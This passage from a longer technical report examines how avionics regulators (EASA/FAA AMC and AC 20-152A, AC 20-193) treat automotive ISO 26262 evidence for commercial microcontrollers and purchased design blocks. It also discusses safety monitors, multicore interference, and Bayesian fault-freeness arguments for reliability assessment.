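The makers help with errata by publishing them in a form that lets an integrator judge the safety implications, and the manuals require integrators to take the errata into account. Another entry in the NXP list concerns a serial interface that can receive incorrect data when software combines a modified transfer format with a continuous clock. An applicant who never uses that combination can justify setting the erratum aside, but any other applicant must devise a workaround and trace it to requirements and design data.

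Activity 6 also requires evidence that new errata are becoming rarer. The MPC5744P's history provides modest evidence of this. NXP added ten errata to one version's list in April 2018, fifteen months after the previous revision, and six more in July 2019, after another fifteen months. A later revision added at least two. But a falling count, like a short errata list, may only reflect less new use.

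Schwierz and Forsberg assume that the maker's configuration management is "in good shape" because Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires plans for configuration and change management, and the manuals and errata clearly identify the revisions they cover. They did not inspect any maker's change records. The applicant would still have to confirm that the maker will send notice of changes, because activity 9 explicitly requires this.

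The manuals describe input and output functions and give software requirements, both of which help with integration. They also cover several failure scenarios, which helps with the failure analysis in activity 12. Calculating failure rates is a major part of hardware development under ISO 26262.

Activity 3 gets a "no" because Schwierz and Forsberg did not consider ISO 26262 the source of requirements for quality management and production, although they expect a thorough third-party assessment to cover both. Carmakers' suppliers can offer other evidence, for example Freescale, which NXP later acquired, listed a quality management system certified under the automotive standard ISO/TS 16949 alongside its ISO 26262 work. An applicant could use that certificate, rather than ISO 26262 compliance, as evidence for part of activity 3.

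Under the memorandum, applicants assess a chip maker's quality management only because chip makers withhold design data. EASA explained in its replies to comments on the draft that without these data nobody can review the design against the device's requirements, so the applicant should assess other evidence. If public information is not enough to assess a highly complex chip, the applicant should get access to the maker's private data. The safety manuals do not remove this need, since they describe the chip rather than the factory or the approval process.

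### Counting service experience

Activities 13 and 14 concern the chip's history in use. The memorandum rates this history as "sufficient" or "low" based on operating hours in three groups of applications. The first group is aircraft applications, including flight, ground operation and equipment tests. The second is safety applications, including space, military aircraft, nuclear, medical, railway and automotive uses. The third is everything else, such as banking, computers and telecommunications. The first issue of the memorandum sets the following thresholds.

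| Level | Experience that counts as sufficient |
|---|---|
| A | At least two years of use, with over 1 million hours in aircraft and safety applications, or over 100,000 such hours plus over 10 million elsewhere |
| B | At least two years of use, with over 100,000 hours in aircraft and safety applications, or over 10,000 such hours plus over 10 million elsewhere |
| C | Over 100,000 hours in all applications together |

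Levels A and B also have an absolute minimum of two years and 1 million hours across all applications. Applicants should not use a chip with less, however well its maker has documented it. One company objected that the two tests seemed to conflict, and EASA replied that they were different criteria. A chip with 200,000 hours in cars and none elsewhere has sufficient experience for level B but falls short of the minimum. Schwierz and Forsberg describe the minimum as a way to keep really novel designs out of aircraft.

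Cars could supply the hours quickly. If each car runs for 300 hours a year, about 1,700 cars with the same chip will together pass 1 million hours in two years, and a successful automotive chip goes into far more cars than that. Schwierz and Forsberg accept that automotive use can earn credit if the applicant can adequately demonstrate it.

In-service experience is hard to demonstrate. ISO 26262 allows a "proven in use" argument, but it does not oblige the chip maker to document how its products are used on the road. The maker knows how many chips it has sold, but it would have to collect data from equipment suppliers and carmakers to find out how long they ran, in which configuration and with what faults. The applicant also has to document the environment and criticality of the use, and hours of operation in a window lift provide little evidence about functions that only a brake controller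 uses.

Some failures may also have gone unnoticed during hours recorded as trouble-free. Mutuel points out that learning from chips in service depends on adequate monitoring, and that microcontrollers typically have far fewer monitors than microprocessors.

For a highly complex chip at level A, a successful claim of sufficient experience would remove only activities 3, 8 and 12. Activity 12 is the failure analysis, where the safety manual is especially useful. The manual's failure data are therefore most useful to an applicant whose chip has passed the absolute minimum but does not yet have sufficient experience, or whose chip's maker cannot document that experience.

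Schwierz and Forsberg may have been too strict in answering "no" for activity 14. The activity requires evidence on the number and nature of design changes and on the rate of errata for each version, and the NXP errata lists contain some of that. They may have answered "no" because ISO 26262 does not specifically require such a history. But they counted errata lists as a benefit under activities 6 and 7, even though ordinary chips also come with them.

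### Product information and the certificate

Seven of the nine benefits come from documents about the chip. Five of these, on usage domain and integration, come from the safety manual, and two come from the errata. The remaining two benefits, on configuration management, depend on the inference that a compliant maker must have followed a certain process, though the authors also point to revision numbers in the published documents. On this evidence, ISO 26262 helps an avionics company mainly because it has led suppliers to disclose information about their products that other chip makers keep private.

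Mutuel's report for the FAA also supports this reading. It lists information about a microcontroller that avionics companies often cannot get, including the type, coverage and limits of its error correction and its response to temporary errors. It adds that a detailed failure-mode analysis is hard to obtain and usually remains the maker's property. The automotive market has made such information easier to get. Freescale presented the safety manual and a safety analysis as documents it passed to the suppliers who build its chips into car systems.

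Mutuel's recommendations give no credit for compliance with ISO 26262. Under them, the applicant collects everything the maker has published, turns it into formal requirements and design data, traces these into the circuit board's design, and verifies the chip as if its maker had worked from requirements. A condition in a safety manual fits this method well. It also avoids a risk of reverse engineering, where a fault may be recorded as intended behaviour, because a test against the maker's description can show that the chip departs from it.

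The method depends on complete documents. *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Airborne Electronic Hardware Issues and Emerging Solutions* (Condra, Horan and colleagues, 2017), another FAA-funded report, found that makers frequently do not give users complete documentation, so an applicant may be unable to determine the usage domain fully. Validating the usage domain of a highly complex chip can also be an extremely large task. Where the analysis falls short, the report recommends a safety net around the chip. Forsberg co-wrote the report, so it is not wholly independent of the 2018 study. AVSI, the research cooperative that organised the underlying project, says on its page *COTS Assurance Methods* that the project ran from 2011 to 2013, so it ended before the three manuals appeared.

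There is a reasonable case for giving the certificate more weight, because a manual's figures depend on the work behind them and an applicant can check only some of them. Mutuel notes that Freescale's microcontrollers let users inject faults into memory to see whether the error correction responds. But in a fault-injection study that Mutuel summarises, most of the critical registers in a microcontroller were hidden from software. An outside assessor who has examined the calculations therefore adds support that the manual alone cannot give to a claim about how many faults in such logic the chip detects. That support applies chiefly to random failures, and is much weaker for a claim that the core contains no design errors.

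The study cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the manual and how much from the certificate, because Schwierz and Forsberg did not examine a chip with a comparable manual but no ISO 26262 compliance, or an ordinary telecommunications chip. They made the yes-or-no judgements themselves and did not estimate how much work each "yes" would save, which they say depends on the equipment. Their "benefit" is also weaker than credit, because in most of the nine activities the applicant still has to do the work and present it to the authority, only with better information.

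Guidance that lists activities has no obvious place for evidence that makes other evidence more believable. Forsberg, Schwierz and Lundqvist (2019), in *Assurance Strategy for New Computing Platforms in Safety-Critical Avionics*, criticise such guidance for assuming that a component is sufficiently assured once the applicant has followed it. They propose an assurance case (a safety case is one form) with two arguments for each property of the chip. The primary argument shows that the chip has the property, for instance through tests of the watchdog timer. The confidence argument explains why the remaining doubt about that demonstration is acceptable. An ISO 26262 certificate could be used in the confidence argument, where the applicant would have to state which doubts it reduces.

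## What the present avionics rules accept from a chip supplier

An applicant who wants credit for an ISO 26262 certificate has to justify that credit under the authorities' current guidance on commercial chips. EASA and the FAA wrote this guidance together as two almost identical documents. EASA published AMC 20-152A in 2020, and the FAA issued advisory circular AC 20-152A in October 2022. Both supplement DO-254 and consist mainly of numbered objectives. The applicant submits a Plan for Hardware Aspects of Certification to the authority, explaining how it will satisfy these objectives.

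Before 2020, EASA applied its expectations for commercial chips project by project, using the memorandum that Schwierz and Forsberg analysed as the common text. EASA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2018) proposed the joint guidance because EASA and the FAA had different expectations, which caused extra work when one authority validated the other's approvals. The two authorities also wanted certification to cost less, and they expected the change to have no effect on safety. Their stated aims did not include reconsidering how much a chip maker's process should count.

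### The authorities' premise

Both documents rest on the premise that chip makers' processes remain unproven for aviation, meaning that evidence is missing. The authorities do not claim that chip makers work carelessly, and a maker could in principle supply the evidence by opening its records, but no objective for commercial chips calls for those records. The authorities also give automotive chips no special treatment. They mention the automotive market alongside consumer electronics and telecommunications, and none of the objectives refers to ISO 26262.

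They also have a reason to be cautious even with a very careful maker. Chips now contain functions that used to occupy separate components. An engineer could once probe the wires between a timer and a processor and watch the signals. When both are on the same piece of silicon, the engineer cannot reach those wires, so each function is harder to verify.

### One microcontroller under objectives COTS-1 to COTS-8

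Suppose an applicant chooses an automotive microcontroller for a level A flight control computer. The chip has two processor cores in lock-step, the ten-millisecond watchdog timer from the earlier examples, and a start-up program that the maker stores permanently in the chip. It also has an Ethernet port the applicant does not need.

Under COTS-1, the applicant classifies the chip as simple or complex. Two cores are enough to make it complex, and the unused Ethernet port also counts, because the criteria cover functions the applicant intends to leave turned off. The applicant lists the complex chips and those near the boundary, and gives its reasons for calling any borderline chip simple, but does not have to classify every part on the circuit board. The other seven objectives apply only to complex chips.

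COTS-2 requires an electronic component management process, which is the applicant's own procedure for selecting parts, confirming their qualification and tracking versions. The process must give the applicant access to the manuals, the errata and information about the maker's changes. At levels A and B, the applicant must also consider the chip's maturity, though the objective sets no minimum number of operating hours, unlike the older memorandum. The FAA regards a complex chip as mature when the risk of misbehaviour is low, and expects that risk to fall as more customers use the chip and the maker publishes its errata. An applicant might therefore prefer a chip that has been used in cars for six years to one released last spring, or choose the newer chip and add protection around it.

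Under COTS-3, an applicant that uses a chip outside its datasheet limits must establish that the chip is reliable and suitable under those conditions. For example, if the maker guarantees operation down to −40 °C but the computer sits in an unheated bay that reaches −55 °C, the applicant might test samples from several production batches at the lower temperature. Within the guaranteed range, the FAA treats the maker's qualification of the chip as establishing its reliability. That qualification does not rule out design errors, because samples that survive heat, cold and ageing can all contain the same one.

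COTS-4 covers microcode, the low-level instructions inside a chip that carry out some of its hardware functions. The FAA's definition includes a BIOS, the program that starts a personal computer. The authorities accept microcode as part of the qualified chip if the maker delivers it, controls its versions and qualifies it together with the chip. If a BIOS meets these conditions, the applicant need not propose a separate way to show compliance for it. If the applicant patches the BIOS to skip a slow memory check, the applicant must propose one.

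This is the clearest case in which the maker's control of its own work spares the applicant a task. A maker that complies with ISO 26262 should be able to document much of what the exception requires, since the standard calls for configuration and change management. But this saves the applicant little work, because accepted microcode is treated like the circuits around it, and the applicant must still deal with the errata, failure modes and use of the whole chip.

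Under COTS-5, the applicant assesses the errata that matter for its equipment and verifies a remedy for each. This works only for errors that someone has found. For example, if the maker reports that the timer ignores a refresh signal that comes too soon after the previous one, the hardware team might ask for a minimum delay between refreshes, which the software team would then have to implement and verify.

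COTS-6 requires the applicant to identify how the functions it uses can fail and to pass this information to the system safety assessment. A watchdog timer, for example, might reset the processor too early, too late or not at all. The applicant must also look for common modes, in which one cause defeats several functions. If the timer and the processor share a clock, a clock failure will stop both. A safety manual can supply much of this information, but only the applicant knows what a late reset would do to the aircraft.

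COTS-7 is probably the most demanding objective. It requires the applicant to define how it will use the chip and to verify that use. The definition includes the chip's functions and their settings, the clocks, the power supply, the temperature range, and the chip's state after power-on and reset. For the timer, the applicant might specify an eight-millisecond limit and a particular clock, and prohibit low-power mode. An engineer would check the limit with a reset test on the real chip.

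At levels A and B, the applicant must also show that unused functions cannot compromise the ones it uses. An Ethernet controller can often write to memory without going through the processor, so an unused one might overwrite flight control data if it were activated by accident. The authorities recommend using an effective means of deactivation where the chip has one. For example, the applicant could cut off the controller's clock and test that the controller stays inactive.

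COTS-8, which applies only at levels A and B, protects the settings the equipment depends on. A stray particle could disable the timer by flipping the bit that enables it, and the computer would still run normally until it needed a reset. The applicant might have the software compare the settings with a stored copy every few milliseconds and restore any that have changed. The register experiments by Green and colleagues show why the settings need this protection.

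Nearly all of this work concerns the applicant's selection, configuration and protection of the chip. The maker's documents help with much of it, but no objective calls for the maker's requirements, design reviews or traceability. The rules therefore attach no explicit credit or penalty to the quality of the maker's development record. This approach has the practical advantage that the authority can check everything it requires without the chip maker's cooperation.

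Some chip makers think avionics companies want more than the usual documents. In a white paper, Intel (2022) reports that it mapped its evidence for ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, a similar industrial standard, to DO-254, and that it offers avionics companies an Airworthiness Evidence Package for levels A to D. Intel is describing its own product, and it says the package is meant to help customers achieve certification, not to replace their work. The package adds radiation analysis, reliability data and reports on field failures and their root causes to the functional safety evidence. Most of these additions fit the COTS objectives better than a record of design reviews would, since they help the applicant judge how the chip will behave in its equipment.

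### Purchased design blocks

The rules give more weight to a supplier's process when the applicant designs its own chip and buys only part of the circuit. This purchased design block, or COTS IP, is a ready-made function that many customers build into their chips. The supplier may deliver it as source code in a hardware description language (which may be encrypted), as a list of connected logic elements, or as a finished physical layout.

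An applicant might design a programmable chip for the flight control computer and buy a controller for the CAN bus, a data link common in cars, which the supplier delivers as encrypted source code. IP-1 covers the choice of controller, which must suit its function and have documents that let the applicant understand, build and verify it. Under IP-2, the applicant then assesses the supplier and its data against five criteria. The table shows what the assessment might find.

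| Criterion in IP-2 | What the supplier offers | What the applicant still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed to build the block into the chip | Timing limits and connection instructions | Nothing further |
| Documentation of all options | A list of settings, without the effects of combining them | Analyse and test its own combination (IP-3) |
| A "trustworthy and reliable process" of verification that covers the applicant's use | Tests of a version with 32 message buffers | Verify the 64-buffer version it will use (IP-4) |
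| Known errors and updates | An errata list and notices of new entries | Nothing further |
| Service experience that shows reliable operation in the same use | Sales figures | Additional assurance work based on DO-254 (IP-3) |

The third criterion is the closest the rules come to crediting the kind of record that ISO 26262 produces. The authorities do not define "trustworthy and reliable", so an applicant could reasonably offer an ISO 26262 certificate and the assessor's report as support. But the supplier's verification must also cover the applicant's use, including the size to which the applicant scales the block. The supplier in the example may have no evidence about 64 buffers, even if its process was excellent.

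Under IP-4, the applicant needs a strategy for verifying the block itself, the block after the applicant's software tools have turned it into a physical circuit, and the block within the chip. The strategy may use reliable test data, test cases and procedures from the supplier. Because CAN is an industry standard, the applicant may also use proven standard tests of compliance with it. The supplier's existing results mainly help with verifying the block itself. For the other two stages, the applicant could rerun the supplier's test cases on its own circuit, since a wrong timing constraint or a badly connected wire would introduce a fault that was absent when the supplier ran its tests.

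IP-5 requires the applicant to record this approach in its plans. IP-6 requires the applicant to write requirements for the functions it uses, for switching off those it does not use, and for controlling the block as the supplier intends. How detailed the other requirements must be depends on the verification strategy. An applicant who relies entirely on testing against requirements must write a complete set for the block under DO-254. This is the same kind of reconstruction that failed with microprocessors, although a CAN controller is far smaller. Credit for the supplier's tests can therefore save a lot of work.

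At levels A and B, the applicant must also use the additional methods in Appendix B of DO-254, as IP-7 confirms. The FAA acknowledges that the applicant may be unable to measure how much of a purchased block's code the tests have exercised, but the applicant may choose safety-specific analysis instead. For a CAN controller, this analysis might focus on the filter that decides which messages to accept. If nothing else would catch a wrongly accepted message, the applicant might require every message to carry a sequence number and an extra check value for the flight control software to examine.

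The authorities don't explain why they credit a supplier's verification for a block but don't mention it for a whole chip. The likeliest reason is that the applicant can partly check the supplier's record for a block. The applicant's chip goes through the DO-254 process, and the applicant can simulate the block, repeat the supplier's tests and observe the signals that enter and leave it. The distinction can still produce odd results. If the maker of the programmable chip had already built the same CAN controller into the silicon, the controller would count as part of a commercial device, and the applicant would follow the COTS objectives without being asked how the controller was developed.

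### When an earlier approval stops counting

Even credit that an applicant has earned under aviation rules can lapse. Objective CD-12 covers previously developed hardware, meaning a custom device that is already in approved aircraft equipment. Suppose the applicant's programmable chip first went into a level C system and the applicant now wants to reuse it. Any of three changes may invalidate the original credit:

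- The part changes. For example, its manufacturer stops making the programmable chip and the applicant moves the design to a successor.
- The use changes, because the chip performs a new function or because its failure would now have a worse effect, as in a level A computer.
- The design environment changes, for example when the applicant rebuilds the circuit with a new version of its design software.

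The applicant must assess the effect of each change and, if the original assurance no longer holds, do whatever additional work DO-254 and the newer objectives require. CD-12 does not cover commercial microcontrollers, whose makers control the design and may revise it without consulting an avionics company. The applicant has to rely on its component management process to learn of such revisions.

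CD-12 is still a useful standard for judging automotive evidence. If moving a device developed under DO-254 from one aircraft system to another can cancel its credit, evidence from a car should need at least as much scrutiny. The chip has a new function, a new environment and usually a more severe failure effect as soon as the avionics company buys it.

The authorities apply similar reasoning to design software. Under CD-11, an applicant who wants credit for a tool's history must provide enough data to show that the history is credible and relevant to the proposed use. For tools that create part of the design, past success is not enough by itself, but it may compensate for particular gaps in the other evidence. The rules therefore allow a track record to support other evidence, much like the confidence argument that Forsberg and colleagues proposed, but they don't explicitly extend this to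 a chip maker's development process.

### Monitors, dissimilar channels and safety nets

A chip that meets the COTS objectives may still contain undetected errors, so designers may also put a safety net around it. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), advisory circular AC 20-193, defines the safety net as independent of the source of the misbehaviour. This mainly helps a company that buys chips because the designer needs to know which outputs are dangerous, but not how the chip might produce them.

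In the flight control computer, a separate monitor could read the position of the pilot's stick, roughly calculate where the elevator should be, and compare this with the microcontroller's command. If the two differ by more than a few degrees for longer than a set time, the monitor disconnects the microcontroller and switches control to a backup. A safety net can also prevent some errors from becoming dangerous, for instance by limiting how fast the elevator moves, and it can restart the failed unit.

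The monitor has to be independent of the chip it checks, because an error that corrupted the command could also disable a monitor running on the same microcontroller. A separate device with its own clock and power supply avoids this. The monitor's task is also much easier than calculating the exact command, so designers may be able to build it from hardware simple enough to test completely.

A designer can also protect against processor errors with dissimilar channels, adding a second computer that performs the same task on a processor from a different maker. If one processor has an error that makes it jump to the wrong instruction, the other probably does not share it, and the outputs will disagree. Comparing two outputs does not reveal which is right, so the aircraft also needs a third channel, a monitor or a safe state to fall back on. Dissimilar processors do not protect against a mistake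 in the requirements, because both computers will implement the same wrong requirement.

Suppose a design error makes the microcontroller issue a dangerous command once in 100,000 flight hours, and the safety net's monitor misses one such command in 1,000. A dangerous command will then reach the elevator once in 100 million hours on average. That is a thousandfold improvement, but it is still ten times too frequent for a catastrophic failure. The applicant would need a better monitor, another layer of protection or a better chip. The applicant also has no reliable way to measure how often an undiscovered design error will produce a dangerous command. Evidence about the chip's design is therefore still useful with a good monitor, although safety depends on it much less.

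### What multicore buyers have to measure

Multi-core processors are the clearest example of how the applicant must make up for information the chip maker keeps private. The FAA issued AC 20-193 in January 2024, two years after its European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022). The FAA's guidance applies to chips with at least two active cores that contribute to functions at levels A to C. It exempts the interaction between cores in lock-step, so its objectives would not apply to the microcontroller in the example, though they would apply to a similar chip with a third core running other software.

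Cores share memory and the internal connections to it, so a program on one core can delay a program on another. Suppose a control task takes three milliseconds alone and must finish within five. If another core starts copying large amounts of data, the control task may have to wait repeatedly for memory and take six milliseconds. This can happen even if neither program contains an error and the two never exchange data, because the delay comes from how the chip decides which memory request to serve first. The FAA uses the term "interference channel" for any property of the chip and its basic software that can cause such a disturbance.

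Under the objective the FAA labels MCP_Resource_Usage_3, the applicant identifies the interference channels that could affect its software and verifies the remedy for each. One remedy might be to let the second core copy data only when the control task is idle. A channel that cannot affect the software in the final configuration needs no remedy, but the applicant must address any new channel it discovers, however late in the project. At level C, the applicant may skip this analysis if the software does not need strict partitioning, but skipping it limits how the applicant may verify the software.

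MCP_Resource_Usage_4 requires the applicant to work out how much traffic the shared parts of the chip can carry and allocate that capacity among the programs. The applicant must then verify, with all the software running on the actual processor in worst-case conditions, that the programs' combined demand stays within that capacity.

The FAA insists on testing the real chip because interference passes through internal mechanisms that the maker regards as proprietary. A simulation of these is less likely to behave like the chip, and so less likely to reveal errors. The applicant might therefore write a program that floods the shared memory with requests from one core, and time the control task on the other. The longest time measured is only a lower bound on the task's worst-case time, because a different combination of requests might delay it further.

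A supplier that knows how its chip orders competing requests can greatly improve these tests. Intel includes an interference analysis in its evidence package, which could point the applicant to channels it would otherwise have to guess. But Intel cannot know which programs the applicant will run together, so the analysis can guide the measurements but not replace them. The FAA also expects the applicant to identify during planning any use of the processor that may need a safety net to handle the remaining failures.

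### The revision of DO-254

These rules will remain in place for some time. EUROCAE, the standard's European publisher, set up a working group in January 2024 to consider an update, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 243* (2024). RTCA publishes the American edition, and its committee works jointly with the European group. RTCA gave the committee the FAA's AC 20-152A, the multicore guidance and SAE International's *ARP7495 Methods to Address Specific Issues Related to COTS Electronic Components* (2020) as starting material. ARP7495 covers twelve hardware issues with commercial parts and describes records an applicant can use to show it has dealt with them.

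In June 2026, the FAA (2026) listed the revised standard, DO-254A, as work in progress and planned to follow it with a new circular, AC 20-152B. EUROCAE's working group page, *Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance*, gives a target publication date of 31 March 2028. Until the authorities recognise the new edition, applicants will keep using the 2000 edition of DO-254 and the 20-152A documents.

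The revision seems unlikely to give chip makers' processes much more weight. StClair (2025), in *RTCA Blog*, reports that the group intends to preserve the standard's philosophy, incorporate the objectives of the 20-152A documents and minimise the effect on current development. These were the group's principles at an early stage, and StClair works for LDRA, which sells certification services. The group also agreed to set aside any subject on which its members cannot reach consensus, which could easily include credit for an automotive development record.

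## How much a process record adds to failure-free testing

An applicant who gets little credit for a chip maker's process could in principle test the finished chip until the results showed that it was safe. To estimate how long that would take, suppose the chip fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e<sup>−λT</sup>, which is about 5% when λ equals 3/T and lower at any higher rate. An engineer who sees no failure in T hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T.

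To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, the engineer needs about three billion failure-free hours. That would take one chip about 340,000 years, or 1,000 chips running in parallel about 340 years. The chips would also need different inputs, since they all share the same design errors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would run for 114 years, on average, before the first one failed.

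The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

### Debugging and dissimilar versions

Finding and fixing errors during testing helps less as the tests go on. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures of a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. The total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program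 and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Using dissimilar versions of a program that vote on the answer may make an aircraft much safer, but nobody can put a trustworthy number on the improvement at these failure rates. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But engineers cannot confirm by testing that the failures are independent. If the true rate of joint failures were one in ten million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would probably show none. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint errors than independence predicts.

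### Confidence that a part has no fault

Process evidence could help because it concerns a different claim, that the chip has no dangerous design fault at all. Reviews and traceability can support some confidence in that claim, and if it is true, the chip will never fail because of such a fault, however long it runs. They do not show how often a faulty chip will fail.

In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) combine this confidence with test results, building on work by Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and others. They use Bayesian inference, a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis as evidence arrives. Their method is conservative because it fills any gap in the assessor's knowledge with the assumption that gives the worst prediction.

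Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any testing, that the part has no fault. If it does have one, it fails with an unknown probability q each time it has to act. Each such occasion is a demand, for example one flight, and the calculation treats demands as independent. The part has handled n demands without failing, and the assessor wants the chance that it will handle N more:

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)<sup>n+N</sup>] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>]

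The denominator is the chance of passing the first n demands. A fault-free part always passes, which contributes θ. A faulty part must pass n times in a row, which contributes (1 − θ)(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. The numerator is the chance of passing all n + N demands. Dividing by the denominator restricts the calculation to parts that have already passed the tests.

The assessor does not know q, so the method uses the value that makes the result as low as possible. This worst-case q is low enough for the part to have passed the tests but high enough for it to fail soon afterwards. A part with a much higher q would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and one with a much lower q will probably survive the future demands as well. With θ = 0.5 and equal numbers of past and future demands, the worst-case q is about 0.88/n, or roughly one failure in 1,100 demands after 1,000 tests.

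In a batch of 1,000 parts where 500 have no fault and 500 have this worst fault, about 207 of the faulty parts survive the tests, so about 707 parts pass. Of these, the 500 good ones and about 86 faulty ones survive an equal number of further demands. A part that passed the tests therefore has a 586/707, or 83%, chance of surviving those further demands. In general, for N = n, the worst-case chance is 2√θ/(1 + √θ). The table applies the same method to other periods.

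| Confidence θ before testing | Next n/10 demands | Next n demands | Next 10n demands | Unlimited demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |

The first row shows zero even for a part that has passed a million tests, because the method allows the assessor to hold any belief about q, including certainty that the part nearly always fails. A sceptic can attribute every success to luck if there is no rival hypothesis that the part is good. Even modest confidence in that hypothesis changes the result considerably.

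An assessor could avoid the zero by assuming that all values of q are equally likely. Strigini and Povyakalo show that this makes predictions far too optimistic, although it sounds cautious because it implies that a faulty part fails half the time on average. A few successes rule out most of the high values of q. With θ = 0.5 and 1,000 successful tests, the assumption gives a 99.95% chance of surviving 1,000 more demands, compared with 83% in the worst case.

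### From flight tests to a fleet

The main attraction for aviation, shown in the last column of the table, is that the part's chance of never failing cannot fall below θ, however long it operates. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that 90% confidence that a part has no catastrophic faults would by itself satisfy the rule that catastrophic failures should not be expected during the life of an aircraft type. The remaining 10% matches the fleet risk that Littlewood and Strigini calculated. But the public would be unlikely to accept that 10% if a faulty system might fail on one flight in a hundred, so the applicant also needs evidence from operation.

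*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) describes how that evidence could build up. Flight tests before approval might cover about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million. No test programme can support a prediction over that range, but the authority at first needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 successful test flights, the worst-case chance of completing the next 10,000 flights without failure is 93%. If those flights, which carry passengers, are free of failures, they become evidence for a larger fleet in the next period. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how certification already works.

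A single failure ends the argument, because it proves that the part has a fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the worst-case prediction then drops to zero and stays there however many successes follow. The assessor can avoid this only with separate evidence that the part is very reliable though imperfect. In one example, an assessor wants a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 successes if nothing fails. The conservative method requires 46,861, and one failure raises the total to 52,320 demands.

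For a commercial microcontroller, θ depends on what counts as a fault. A chip with published errata has known faults, so θ is zero if the claim covers the whole device. The applicant would have to make a narrower claim, that no unknown fault can cause a dangerous failure within the usage domain.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that claims about the absence of faults would suit ISO 26262's safety elements out of context, since confidence in such a claim does not depend on how often each demand occurs. An aircraft may use a timer far more often than a car does, but a correct timer works in both. The range of demands and the required responses have to be the same, however, so the claim would not apply if the aircraft needed a faster reset than the car.

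### What could justify θ

Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways to support a value for θ. The first relies on the developer's earlier products. If the same team used the same process for ten similar chips and nobody ever found a dangerous fault in them, the eleventh may well be fault-free too. But if the ten are a random sample of what the process produces, they show with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of its products are fault-free. Showing 90% with the same confidence would take 29 such chips, and few chip makers have 29 comparable microcontrollers.

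The second approach estimates how many faults the designers make and how many the checks catch. Suppose a design typically contains 20 dangerous faults before verification, and verification has a 99% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds all 20 is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. At 95% per fault, the chance falls to 36%, so θ depends heavily on a detection rate that somebody would have to measure.

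Both approaches also have the problem that nobody can be certain an old product was free of faults. Its long operation may only show that any remaining fault very rarely causes a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo deal with this by replacing a failure probability of zero with a very small one, which works if the probability is small enough for the period in question.

Hardly anyone has collected the data needed to predict reliability from the development process. Strigini and Povyakalo write that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions keeps the failure rate below a given threshold. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, find it astonishing that users of the industrial standard IEC 61508 still disagree about what compliance implies for reliability. Developers do not record how often a property they have "proved" later turns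 out to be false. DO-178C, the current edition of the avionics software standard, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes it, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

### What aviation's safety record shows

Airliners have depended on software for decades and it has seldom caused disasters, so defenders of the standards can answer that the standards work. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, agree that aviation software has a good safety record, but they add that little is known about whether the standards work, or even what "working" means.

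The safety record is weak evidence for the standards because many other things affect safety. Aircraft have monitors, backup channels and trained pilots, and their makers employ experienced engineers who might have written good software under other rules. There is no comparable fleet whose software was developed without the standards. The number of flights also shows less than it seems to. Even if none of the A320 family's first 62 million flights had suffered a catastrophic software failure, this would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 20 million flights.

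The record gives even less support to a chip developed for cars, because any confidence it justifies is in the process that aviation companies followed. ISO 26262, the automotive standard, is weaker than DO-254 in traceability and independent verification. An automotive chip maker would need its own record of how often dangerous design faults turned up in compliant chips after release.

Rushby and colleagues propose a way to estimate θ for DO-178C. The standard has 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for level B, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. In their theory, the extra objectives at the higher levels give more confidence that the software has no fault. They suggest asking certifiers to imagine 100 programs that met one group of objectives and to estimate how many might ever fail because of the errors that group is meant to prevent. They also suggest counting programs in service that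 have never shown such a failure.

This would at least put the experts' beliefs into numbers. It would also show how hard it is to reach a high θ. If a standard had ten such groups and each let through a dangerous fault in one program out of 100, independently of the others, θ would be about 0.90. But the certifiers' answers might be no better than guesses. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. A certifier deals with few systems and rarely learns their true failure rates.

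Others have tried to write down the reasoning behind the standards before quantifying it. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, started by looking for the assumptions the guidance relies on and its claims about test coverage. Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*, continued looking for the safety argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. Once the argument is written out, a critic can ask what supports the step from "the developer met the objectives" to "the software is fit for use" and see which missing data to collect.

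### Overarching Properties

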